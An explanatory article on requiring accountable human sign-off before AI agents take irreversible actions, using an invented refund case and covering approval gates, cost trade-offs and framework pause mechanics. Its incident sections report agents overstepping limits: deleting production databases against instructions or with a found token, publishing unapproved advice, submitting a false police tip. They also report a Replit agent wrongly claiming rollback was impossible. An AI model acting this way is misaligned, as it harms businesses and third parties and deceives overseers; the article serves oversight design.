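# Human sign-off for AI agents: why there is no standard way to get an accountable answer before an irreversible action

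## What does an agent need when it reaches a step it should not take alone?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with some independence from its user. The tools distinguish it from a chatbot. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product and engineering teams, also does not count simple chatbots as agents because their models do not control the workflow. Some tools fetch data (search a customer database, read a PDF), and others act on other systems (send an email, update a customer record). An agent can also use another agent as a tool.

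An agent uses a tool by issuing a tool call, a structured request to another program, such as "look up order 8841" or "refund order 8841, 4,000 dollars". The two requests look similar, but one reads a database and the other moves money, possibly for good. An irreversible action is one whose effect the organisation cannot reliably undo on its own, such as a sent message or a settled payment. The company can ask for its money back, but this is a compensating action, a later step meant to cancel an earlier one, and it may fail or come too late.

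Businesses now let agents issue refunds, send contracts and change records. Most of the agents' tool calls need no human attention, but a few commit the business to something. Before one of those goes ahead, the business may want an answer from an approver, a person with the authority to permit or refuse the action. An approval gate is the point at which software holds the action until the approver has answered.

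### The 4,000-dollar refund

In an invented but ordinary case, a small firm orders desks from an office-furniture supplier, and they arrive with cracked tops. Someone at the firm opens the supplier's support chat, where an AI agent answers. The agent calls separate tools to look up order 8841, open the customer's photographs, and fetch the refund policy. The policy covers damage in transit, and the refund comes to 4,000 dollars. The supplier lets the agent refund up to 500 dollars without asking anyone. The finance manager decides on larger refunds, but she is not in the chat and has never heard of this customer.

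Where the supplier put the limit determines what keeps the agent from paying anyway. If the 500-dollar limit appears only in the agent's instructions, nothing prevents the payment except the model's tendency to follow instructions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about role prompts in general, which steer behaviour but do not by themselves set an enforceable boundary. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a paper on authorizing agents' actions, the decision to run a tool call is currently made either in the model, through its training, or in the application, through ad hoc checks on inputs. Even a crude check outside the model would be an improvement for the supplier, since a few lines of code can compare the amount with 500 and hold the call if it is over the limit. OpenAI lists "authorizing large refunds" among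 the high-risk actions that should trigger human oversight, at least until confidence in the agent has grown.

The code holds the refund, and the agent needs an answer from somebody outside the conversation. Often the agent, or code its developer wrote, sends that person a chat message ("OK to refund the damaged order?") and waits for a thumbs-up.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft protocol for joint work by people and agents, starts from a very similar case. A support agent proposes a credit above a policy threshold. A human reviewer changes the amount and records a reason. The new amount crosses a second threshold, so another reviewer has to join before a different agent pays. Weeks later, an auditor wants to reconstruct the whole sequence. The authors concede that most enterprise teams can build some version of this flow today, but object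 that each team builds it inside its own application code. As a result, a review decision looks different in a ticketing tool and in a document platform, and the log may show that something happened but not why a person agreed to it.

### Confirming, deciding and merely being able to

People say "approved" about at least three different events, and the refund pulls them apart.

An agent can ask its user to confirm an action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific workflows whose coding agents show the user a proposed action, such as submitting a workflow, and wait for a yes or no. The agents can edit files in the user's own project directories without asking. This arrangement makes sense when the user owns the files and will live with the result. Much thinking about agents assumes that the human who matters is the user. For example, the Knight First Amendment Institute's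 *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without user involvement, and bases its five levels on roles the user can take. But in the refund case the user is the customer, who will readily confirm a refund of 4,000 dollars. The customer's answer can help the agent check the order number, but it cannot authorize the payment.

The finance manager's answer is a stakeholder's decision. A stakeholder is anyone who is affected by an action or accountable for it, whether or not they use the agent. The finance manager may never have opened the support tool, but she is accountable for the money and can refuse a refund that both the customer and the agent have judged fair.

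Technical permission determines only whether the call will run. Suppose the supplier pays refunds through Stripe, a payments company. Software reaches a Stripe account with an API key, a string of characters that authenticates each request. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that any person, agent or system holding the account's secret key can do anything in the account, including issue refunds. A restricted key limits this access with a setting of Read, Write or None for each kind of resource. With Write access to refunds, the agent can make a 4,000-dollar refund as easily as a 40-dollar one, even though nobody has decided whether to refund the desks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

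Stripe has built this distinction into its product. An administrator can tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent. According to Stripe's *API keys*, the tagged key works like any other restricted key for authentication and permissions, but approval rules also apply to it. When the agent attempts a refund that triggers a rule, according to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, Stripe returns an `approval_required` error and sends a request to the designated reviewers. Stripe completes the refund itself if a reviewer approves it, and nothing changes if the reviewer denies it.

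The research vocabulary is less precise. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between a permission (a specific operation that policy allows), a grant (part of the user's authority, delegated to the agent under stated conditions) and an approval (an explicit confirmation from "a user or designated reviewer"). Letting either person approve is harmless for a coding assistant, but it hides the difficulty in the refund case, where only one of them can commit the supplier's money.

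A refund can still fail after a manager approves it, so an agent that tells the customer "your refund has gone through" as soon as the manager agrees may be wrong. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) treats the proposal, the authorization or approval, the command, the attempt and the actual change of state as separate stages, and points out that a system can refuse an approved operation without contradiction. Stripe likewise issues one event when a reviewer approves a request and another when the action succeeds or fails.

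### What makes an answer accountable

Suppose the manager replies "yes". The supplier can rely on that reply, and defend it later, if seven things hold:

1. The request reached the right person.
2. The system verified that person's identity.
3. That person had authority for this amount.
4. The approver saw the exact action and the evidence for it.
5. The request had a deadline, with a known result if nobody answered.
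6. The reply authorised one particular action and no other (this tie is called binding).
7. A record of all this survives.

The right person is the hardest for software to supply, because the organisation may never have written down who that is. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical consumer-goods company that deploys an agent to pre-approve discount requests and configures it from the roles in its software. The agent follows documented policy exactly, but the person the company relies on for such decisions has no formal authority in the system. In the refund case, the request might go to a manager who changed jobs in the spring. It might also go to the head of support, who wants the complaint closed and approves the refund, and finance discovers the payment at the end of the month.

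Identity failures are harder to notice. A reply of "approved" under the finance manager's display name could come from anyone at her unlocked laptop. A customer could also type into the support chat that finance has already agreed. An agent reads text from many sources, and a message claiming approval doesn't prove that anyone gave it. Zhou and Zhang state the rule that information an agent picks up along the way can inform its decisions but does not grant it authority. Shahid and colleagues offer an optional module that ties each human participant to a login through OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard, so that the name on a decision is backed by more than a display name.

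Verifying an approver's identity does not establish how much she can approve. The finance manager may be who she appears to be but have authority to sign for only 2,500 dollars. Without a check on her limit, a larger refund would go out with her approval. The second threshold in the CHAP example exists to prevent this. Authority also depends on who made the request. Separation of duties, an old principle of financial control, holds that whoever proposes or carries out an action must not also approve it. Stripe enforces a version of this by preventing users from approving their own requests.

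Next, what did she see? "OK to refund the damaged order?" contains no amount, and she may have a 400-dollar order in mind. She needs the sum, the order and the account that will receive the money. She also needs the photographs, the policy clause, and some indication of whether the supplier has already shipped replacement desks. Stripe lets the requester attach a justification, and the example in its documentation reads "Customer support request for Jenny Rosen". A note like that would tell the manager who complained and nothing about the damage. When the agent writes the justification, the manager is also reading the case for the refund as told by the software that proposed it, which is a good reason to show her the photographs directly. (Whether approvers look closely at what they get is a separate question, especially after the fiftieth request of the week.)

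The agent also needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers. Suppose the manager is on leave. If the developer set no deadline, the customer waits indefinitely. If the developer wrote a timeout that lets the program continue, it proceeds as if she had approved. Stripe's requests expire after 14 days and no refund goes out, which protects the supplier's money but leaves the customer with broken desks and no refund. Shahid and colleagues provide for short questions with a deadline and a default answer, and they insist on distinguishing abstention from silence. A manager who replies "this isn't mine to decide" has shown that the request should go to someone else, while one who doesn't reply because she is on a plane has given no information. Software that logs both as "no response" will handle at least one of them badly.

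An approval must be bound to the exact operation it covers, or a good answer can still lead to a wrong payment. Suppose the manager approves 4,000 dollars on order 8841, but the agent then finds a delivery charge it had missed and submits 4,600. Or suppose the connection drops after the refund goes through, and the agent, having received no acknowledgement, sends the call again, so the customer gets 8,000. Zhou and Zhang describe both problems in general terms: a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, and a delayed operation can outlast the approval under which the agent prepared it. One of the systems they survey, SUDP, ties the approval to a standardised description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials, checks the approval and executes only the matching operation, so the agent never holds an approval it could use for anything else. CHAP identifies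 the exact draft a reviewer worked from by its content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the document that changes if the document is altered.

Finally, the agent needs a record of the approval. If an auditor asks three months later why 4,000 dollars left the account, and the supplier has only a thumbs-up in a chat thread, that is weak evidence because someone may have edited the message above it. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, would store the result of each confirmation, who gave it, its scope and the version of the policy in force. The policy version is easy to overlook, but the limits may change before the audit. If the supplier has since raised the agent's limit to 5,000 dollars or lowered the manager's, the auditor will need the old policy to understand why the agent had to ask her or why she was allowed to answer. Stripe helps with this by logging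 changes to the rules as well as the decisions. Even a complete record can't show that the manager thought about the refund, and Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't defend against a person who approves without reading.

Stripe's approval gate provides much of what is on this list for refunds made through Stripe. But the same complaint may also lead the agent to order replacement desks from a warehouse, email the customer an admission of fault, and correct an entry in the accounts. Those actions go through other companies' software, and each system has its own approval gate or none at all.

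### How often agents reach such a step

The best available numbers come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public interface through which customers' software uses Claude, and used Claude to classify each one. It found that 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

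That last share amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and it probably understates how often a piece of work includes an irreversible step. The furniture agent made three lookups before it proposed one payment, so three of its four calls were harmless even though the whole case depended on the payment. Anthropic notes that sampling by call gives extra weight to deployments that make many calls in a row, such as repeated file edits in programming. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering. Customer service, finance and e-commerce, where refunds occur, each made up no more than a few percent.

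For privacy reasons, the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it was sometimes wrong when it found one, for instance because a transcript contained a person's message that the software was only moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, the estimates also miss review that happens later in a customer's own systems, which the researchers could not observe. If the furniture agent had run on Claude, they might not have seen the manager's approval inside Stripe.

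Claude judged each call separately, using the instructions and conversation history that came with it. The researchers could not link requests into full agent sessions. The classifications also do not separate production use from tests, so some of the apparent financial trades may never have taken place. The sample covers only one provider's traffic from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have spread a good deal since.

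For the refund, the most important limit is that "in the loop" covers almost any kind of human involvement. The customer typing into the support chat counts, and so does an employee who clicks "continue" with no authority over the money. The 80% figure is similarly broad, because it counts a restricted key as a safeguard even if nobody reviews the payments made with it. The study has no figure for how often a person with the authority to decide saw the action and approved it.

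## Which actions should wait for a person?

Anthropic's figure of 0.8% comes from judging each tool call either reversible or irreversible. A business deciding which actions need a person's approval needs a finer measure, because it can undo many mistakes only partly, only within a limited time, or only with someone else's help.

### Who controls the undo

Suppose the furniture supplier's agent overwrites a delivery address in the customer database. The supplier's staff can restore the old address from a backup without relying on anyone outside the company, as long as the backup is recent, works, and is stored where the same mistake could not affect it. They will have to re-enter anything they added since the backup ran.

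A refund to the wrong customer is harder to reverse. Once the payment has settled, the supplier needs the customer to send the money back, and for 40 dollars the supplier will probably do no more than ask.

A supplier usually can't cancel a signed contract on its own. Unless the contract has a cancellation clause it can use, the supplier has to negotiate a release, and the other party can charge for agreeing.

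Some mail programs hold a message for a few seconds before sending it, but after that nobody can take back an email to an outsider, because the recipient has a copy. If a supplier's agent admits fault in an email to a customer, the supplier can send a correction, but the customer may have already forwarded the admission to a lawyer.

The same action can be reversible by one route and irreversible by another. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, let customers delete a storage volume from its web dashboard or through its API, the interface that other programs use. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that customers could cancel a dashboard deletion for 48 hours, while an API deletion took effect at once. Anyone who tested deletion in the dashboard and labelled it "reversible" would have been wrong about an agent using the API.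 Railway now applies the 48-hour window to both. Such a delay is often better than an approver, because it needs no one's attention unless something has gone wrong.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking the finance manager takes her time and makes the customer wait. A simple rule compares the cost of the review and delay with the loss her review might prevent. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, q the chance that she catches a wrong action, L the loss that the supplier cannot recover, and c the cost of the review and delay.

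If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks first, the supplier pays c every time. It also still loses L whenever the action is wrong and the approver misses it, which has a probability of p × (1 − q). So asking is cheaper when

c + p × (1 − q) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × q × L > c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of the agent's proposed refunds are wrong, the manager catches half of those, and each request costs 3 dollars (about four and a half minutes at 40 dollars an hour). The break-even loss is 3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5), or 300 dollars. If the supplier could recover nothing from a mistaken refund, asking about the 4,000-dollar refund would save an average of 40 dollars at a cost of 3 dollars. Asking about a 40-dollar refund would save an average of 40 cents at the same cost.

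L, the loss from a wrong refund, is usually smaller than the refund itself. If the supplier recovers 40% of the money it pays out by mistake, a wrong 500-dollar refund costs it 300 dollars, and the 500-dollar limit in the example is about right.

The break-even point moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Situation | p | q | c | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 50% | $3 | $300 |
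| More reliable agent | 0.5% | 50% | $3 | $1,200 |
| Inattentive approver | 2% | 10% | $3 | $1,500 |
| Slow, careful review | 2% | 90% | $12 | $667 |

An inattentive approver raises the threshold, because a review that catches little is worthwhile only when the stakes are high. The supplier might do better to improve the review or remove the agent's ability to take the action. Asking more often can also lower q through approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many similar requests.

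Careful review costs 9 dollars more than quick review and catches an extra 40% of errors, so it pays for itself once the loss from an error exceeds 9 ÷ (0.02 × 0.4), or 1,125 dollars. On these numbers, the supplier should let small refunds through without review, have someone quickly check the medium-sized ones, and have someone open the photographs for the 4,000-dollar one.

The formula assumes that the approver never refuses a correct refund. If she wrongly refuses one in a hundred, and each refusal costs 100 dollars in lost goodwill, that adds about a dollar to c and moves the break-even loss to about 400 dollars. Delay can also be more dangerous than acting without approval. For example, an agent that freezes suspicious payments may do more harm by waiting for an answer than by freezing a few legitimate payments.

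For refunds, the supplier can estimate p, the chance of error, by counting the mistakes in a random sample of old ones. Nobody has a useful sample of deleted production databases, but a rough guess is enough when the possible loss is very large. If the loss would be a million dollars and the approver catches half of all errors, a 3-dollar question is worth asking unless the chance of error is below about 6 in a million, and few businesses could claim that an agent's error rate is that low.

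### What the formula leaves out

Some decisions require a particular person's approval even when asking costs more than it saves. A 50-dollar change to a contract is far below the break-even loss, but the supplier may still need the signature of someone who can legally bind the company. Similarly, if a company's separation-of-duties policy requires a second person to release payments, that requirement applies however reliable the agent is.

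The formula also counts only the losses that the supplier chooses to include. If its agent emails one customer's address and complaint to another, the first customer loses some privacy, but the supplier may lose nothing. A business can include an estimate of harm to outsiders in L, but it has an incentive to make that estimate low. A flat prohibition is easier to defend than an estimate when an action could seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk.

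Small actions can add up. The rule would let through every one of 200 refunds of 40 dollars, which total 8,000 dollars. This is the right result if the errors are independent, because about four refunds would be wrong, and reviewing all 200 would cost 600 dollars to save about 80. But an agent's errors often share a cause. If it has misread the refund policy, all 200 may be wrong. If there is a 2% chance of that and the manager has an even chance of noticing, a single question about the whole batch costs 3 dollars and saves 80 on average. The supplier should therefore ask once about the whole batch, which requires software that can detect the pattern across refunds.

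### Ways of drawing the line

In practice nobody calculates p × q × L for each tool call. Developers instead use rules that software can check, and each rule misses different mistakes.

The easiest way to decide which actions should wait for a person is by tool. *When AI agents go rogue* (Cressler, 2026) describes the version built into Agno, a software framework for agents, in which routine tools run freely, risky ones wait for a confirmation, and irreversible ones wait for an administrator's sign-off. This is simple to set up and audit. It works well for a tool that does one thing, such as sending a contract, but it treats a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund alike. It works badly for a web browser or a command line, through which an agent can do almost anything.

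An amount limit, like the supplier's 500 dollars, fixes the refund problem but doesn't help with emails or deletions, which have no amount. An agent can also get past the limit without meaning to. If a refund of 4,000 dollars fails and the agent tries eight refunds of 500 dollars, each one is within the limit.

Sorting actions by their effects comes closer to what matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong. Software checks each action first against a list of prohibitions, which always take precedence, and then against a list of low-risk actions that may run. Both lists are standing rules, meaning they are set in advance and decide later cases without asking anyone. A person decides on anything that matches neither list, including actions nobody foresaw.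 Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions and very fine ones are hard to maintain. Classifying an action also requires knowing what it does, and people are often wrong about that.

Low confidence reported by the model is a fair reason for the agent to ask a person, but it should not be the only trigger. Confidence is at best an estimate of p, and it leaves out the amount at stake. If the model is correctly 99% sure of a 4,000-dollar refund, the agent should still ask, because the expected saving is 20 dollars. If the model is 80% sure of a 20-dollar refund, the agent should go ahead, because the expected saving from asking is only 2 dollars. The worst mistakes may also come with high confidence, so high confidence is a poor reason to skip a question.

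A running budget limits losses that build up over many actions. With a limit of 1,000 dollars a day, the first 25 refunds of 40 dollars go through and the 26th waits, so a misread policy costs at most 1,000 dollars before someone looks. The same limit would stop the third of the eight 500-dollar refunds. Huang and Zhou recommend budget caps and rate limits for actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". But the approver has to see the whole series of refunds. If the request shows her only the 26th, she will approve it as an ordinary 40-dollar payment.

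A sensible supplier would combine several of these. It would apply prohibitions and legal requirements first, then limits by effect and amount, with an overall budget covering everything.

### PocketOS: a deletion nobody requested

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the project had explicit safety rules. The rule he quotes on destructive commands told the agent never to run them in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked. Read literally, that rule didn't cover storage.

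The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without knowing that it also gave full control of everything else in the account. One API call deleted the production database in nine seconds, along with the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. The latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

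Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. But Crane could not find out for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible. The deletion was still irreversible for PocketOS, because only Railway could undo it.

An approval gate inside Railway's API would have held the call, but a person might still have approved it, depending on how the approval request was worded. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits the events. If the agent had written the approval request, it might have read "Delete the staging volume to fix a credential error?", and a busy developer could easily have agreed. The developer would almost certainly have refused if Railway's software had written the request from its own records and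 named the production database and the backups.

As with the supplier's refund limit, an instruction to the agent is not enough. In *The missing primitive*, an article promoting an approval tool, the developer mightbesaad points out that an instruction to request approval is not enough either, so the deletion itself has to fail until a person agrees. Crane also wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete on its own, as well as tokens with narrower permissions. Narrower tokens would have been the simpler remedy, because a token that could only manage domains would have stopped the deletion without anyone having to answer a question.

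### Replit: an undo that the agent denied

A similar case occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a coding service with an AI agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted a database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. Replit changed its product afterwards, so the case is now mostly of historical interest.

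The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduces. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The PocketOS agent appears to have misjudged reversibility before it acted, and this agent misjudged it afterwards. A developer who lets the model estimate L should expect errors in both directions. A user who trusted the agent more might have abandoned recoverable data.

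A gate on database commands would very probably have caught this deletion. Lemkin, who owned the application, was the right person to ask, but he had already refused, so there was no need to ask him again. During a freeze, software should apply his refusal as a standing rule and block the command. Replit's remedies were closer to such a rule than to an approval gate. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development and production databases.

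### Meta: a forum post that looked harmless

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer publicly without getting approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that only the engineer who had asked for the analysis was supposed to see it. The advice was wrong. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a second employee followed it, and for nearly two hours employees had unauthorized access to systems holding sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Closing the access again could not undo what employees had already seen, though a Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data.

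Cressler, whose article promotes Agno's approval features, claims that one confirmation prompt would have prevented the whole exposure. That is plausible if the engineer wanted a private answer and would have refused to publish it. But the engineer might also have read the advice, found it reasonable and approved the post. The damage came from a technical error in the advice, which the engineer may have been no more likely to notice than the colleague who followed it.

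Most of the usual criteria would have let this post through without approval, because it involved no money and its author could delete it. A rule based on effect would have stopped it for review if the rule covered anything the agent publishes to people other than its user. The later change that opened the data should also have required approval from someone responsible for that data. That person might have caught the bad advice even if a colleague had given it.

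### Philadelphia: a form that the instructions allowed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted the form. The page gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

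Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data, or make "destructive" submissions. The company says these instructions did not rule out submitting forms, so, like the git rule at PocketOS, they covered some dangers but not the one that arose.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police found the tip marked as spam and said it had never gone to investigators. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them, 81 days after it was submitted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is a fair description of the outcome, but it was the police department's spam filter that limited the damage. Anthropic did nothing to limit it at the time and could not have known that the filter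 would.

Requiring a person to approve each form submission would have worked, since anyone who read the text beforehand would surely have stopped it. It would also have been clumsy, because nobody at Anthropic had the authority to approve a false witness statement, and a test on random websites could produce a stream of forms for someone to read. Blocking all submissions, or running the test on copies of the pages, would have been simpler and safer. A formula that counted only Anthropic's losses would have left out the people at risk, who were the detectives and the victim's family.

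A cap on repeated submissions could have helped elsewhere in Anthropic's testing. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) relays press reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of the 20.

In another test, Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step. Claude submitted the form by mistake several times because it expected another confirmation page. An instruction to stop before the irreversible step works only if the agent can tell which step that is, but a button marked "Continue" may either open a summary page or submit the form. Software that holds the outgoing submission doesn't depend on the agent guessing correctly.

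## How do agents ask people today?

The simplest way for an agent to ask the finance manager about the $4,000 refund is to post in Slack or Teams, email her or open a ticket, and treat an "ok" as permission.

### A refund approved in chat

On Monday afternoon the agent posts "OK to refund the damaged order?" in the supplier's finance channel. The finance manager has gone home, but the head of support follows the channel and replies "ok". If the code accepts any reply, the 4,000-dollar refund is paid even though the head of support has no authority to approve it.

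Suppose the developer anticipated that and made the code wait for a reply from the manager herself. On Tuesday at nine she writes "ok, will look at this later". A program that searches for the word "ok" pays immediately. A language model would probably read the sentence correctly, but it would have trouble interpreting a thumbs-up, which some people use for "yes" and others for "seen".

Suppose the code survives that too, and checks the channel every hour. At five past ten the manager writes "fine, go ahead". Ten minutes later the customer reports that two of the six desks are usable after all, so the right refund is now about 2,700 dollars. The manager's message contains no amount, so the code can't check it against the new figure. Then a colleague in the warehouse adds "wait, we shipped replacements yesterday". The two answers now conflict, and nobody has decided whether to follow the first,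 the last or the more senior person's. The people in the channel would sort this out in a minute, but code that looks only for the manager's name and a yes will pay out 4,000 dollars at eleven.

If she had been on leave, the question would have scrolled out of sight by Wednesday. Chat has no rule for what happens when nobody answers unless the developer writes one, and it has no reminders. Months later, an auditor would find "fine, go ahead" in Slack, a refund call in the agent's log and a payment at the payments company, with no reference number connecting them.

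A ticket leaves a better record, since it has a number and a history of who changed it. But often anyone on the team can set a ticket to "approved", and the ticket can't block a payment unless the payment code checks it. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) describes three teams that all say they require human approval. One has a card with buttons in Microsoft Teams, but no workflow is waiting for the click. In another, the program that requests the action fills in the "approved" field itself. Only the last team's run stops before the tool call and resumes when an identified person decides.

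An agent can email a person and wait for an answer before it acts. *Reliable Customer Service Agent*, a tutorial from DBOS, a company that makes software for long-running programs, includes working code for a case that closely resembles the supplier's. The agent emails requests for refunds over 1,000 dollars to one administrator, whose address the developer sets in advance. The email gives the order number, item, date and price, with one link to approve and another to reject. If the administrator doesn't respond within a week, the refund is rejected.

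The code behind the links doesn't check who opened them, though. Anyone who is forwarded the email can approve the refund. Some corporate mail filters open links to test them for malware, which could also approve it. The code also doesn't check whether a refund for the same order is already pending, so a customer who asks twice may generate two emails, and the administrator could approve one and reject the other. These gaps matter even in a tutorial that isn't a finished product, because developers copy code from tutorials.

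### Why teams stay with chat

Everyone already has the channel open. Posting a message takes a few lines of code, and nobody needs training to answer one. The people in the channel also know who decides what. If the finance manager changed jobs last week, someone will write "Priya handles these now" before anyone updates the directory.

Chat may also be the economical choice for a small firm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the supplier's agent proposes 150 refunds a year of 4,000 dollars each, and that 2% are wrong. Those three wrong refunds total 12,000 dollars. If a proper gate raised the share of errors the manager catches from 50% to 60%, it would save 1,200 dollars a year, which pays for only a few days of a developer's time. Chat stops being the economical choice at ten times the volume, or when an auditor won't accept chat threads.

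It is hard to say how many businesses work this way. According to Heed's *Why Slack and Email Are Not a Human-in-the-Loop Strategy* (2026), most approval requests go through whatever tool the team already had open, but Heed sells a replacement for those tools and offers no survey data. Van Johnson (2026), in *Laravel AI SDK Ships a Human-in-the-Loop API*, writes that plenty of teams using Laravel, a web framework, had built their own approval layer, usually from a queued job, a database flag and an admin panel. Both accounts are anecdotal. Anthropic's study of tool calls can't answer the question either, because it had no access to reviews in customers' own systems.

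### How software waits for a person

An agent is a running program, and it may stop before the manager answers. *Building AI Agents That Wait For Humans* (Sattiraju, 2026) gives the example of an agent that analyses a technical incident at 2 a.m. and needs an approval that will come at 9. In the meantime, the server may restart or the host may shut down idle machines. On AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, code that simply waits for a reviewer can block the health checks and lose its session after 15 minutes, according to guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS (*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*).

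The usual remedy is to stop the program on purpose and save its state, meaning the conversation so far, the tool call it wants to make and its place in the procedure. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* sets out the sequence for the Agents SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents:

1. The model proposes a call to a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval. The toolkit records an interruption and doesn't run the tool.
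2. The toolkit returns the pending call to the developer's application, along with a saved state.
3. The application approves or rejects the call. If that will take a while, it stores the state in the meantime.
4. The application hands the state back, and the same run continues.

Bugs tend to appear when an agent resumes after a pause. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, reruns from the start the whole step that contained the pause, according to its maker, LangChain. If that step messages the manager before pausing, her answer makes the agent send the question again. If it issues a credit note before pausing, the supplier gets two. LangChain therefore tells developers to put such actions after the pause, or to make them idempotent, so that running them twice has the same effect as running them once.

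LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order, so when one step asks two questions, an answer can go to the wrong one. Suppose a step asks the warehouse whether the desks are beyond repair and then asks finance to approve the refund. If the rerun skips the warehouse question because somebody has already answered it, the finance question becomes the first one and receives the warehouse's "yes", so finance never sees the request. LangChain warns developers against skipping questions conditionally for this reason.

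Circumstances can also change while an agent waits for approval. LangChain advises developers to re-read prices, stock and policy before acting on an old approval, which in the supplier's case would have revealed the replacement desks. Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, adds the approver's permissions to the list, since she may have changed roles while the request was waiting. The agent itself may also change. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, developers who expect long waits should store a version marker with the saved state, so that a run doesn't resume with different tools from those it had when it paused.

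Bell (2025), in *Building an AI Agent that puts humans in the loop with Knock*, describes an agent that issues a payment card when an administrator clicks an approval link, and acknowledges that in the first version a second click issues a second card. Bell's fix stores a status for each tool call and ignores any click unless the status is still "requested". In the published code, however, the status changes only after the card is issued, so a fast second click might still produce another card. Changing the status first would prevent this, but a crash between the two steps could leave an approved customer without a card.

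### What the products supply, and what they leave out

Most agent frameworks now have some version of this pause, as do durable workflow engines and office automation software. A durable workflow engine, such as DBOS or Amazon's Step Functions, records each completed step of a long process in a database so that the process can continue after a crash. UiPath's office automation software gives the approver a form and a task list, as *Creating agent escalations with Action apps* explains. These products differ considerably in which work they leave to the developer.

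| Product | Who answers | If nobody answers | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph interrupts | Anyone the application allows to resume the run | The run waits indefinitely | The saved state |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Anyone the application asks | The run waits until the application resumes it | The decision, in the saved state |
| Amazon Bedrock confirmation | Normally the application's own user | The application has to handle it | Whatever the application logs |
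| AWS Step Functions | A reviewer, through an approval application | A timeout set by the developer, then a backup reviewer or a block | Execution history, plus the approval application's logs |
| UiPath escalations | The user assigned to the task | The agent stays suspended | The task and a trace of the run |
| DBOS tutorial | Anyone who opens the emailed link | Rejection after a week | The order's status and a log line |

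LangGraph lets a developer require an answer in a set form, such as a yes or no, a note and an amount, and rejects replies that don't fit. It accepts a correctly completed reply whether it comes from the head of support or the finance manager, so the developer still has to check who answered and whether they had the authority to approve the action.

LangChain's advice is better when the approval happens in another system. The agent submits the job there, saves the job's identifier and pauses. When somebody resumes the run, the agent takes this only as a sign that a person has come back, and checks the job's status for the decision. If the details change, the agent has to submit a new job. The supplier could work this way today with Stripe's approval rules. The finance manager would decide in Stripe, and a stray "ok" in chat would not release anything.

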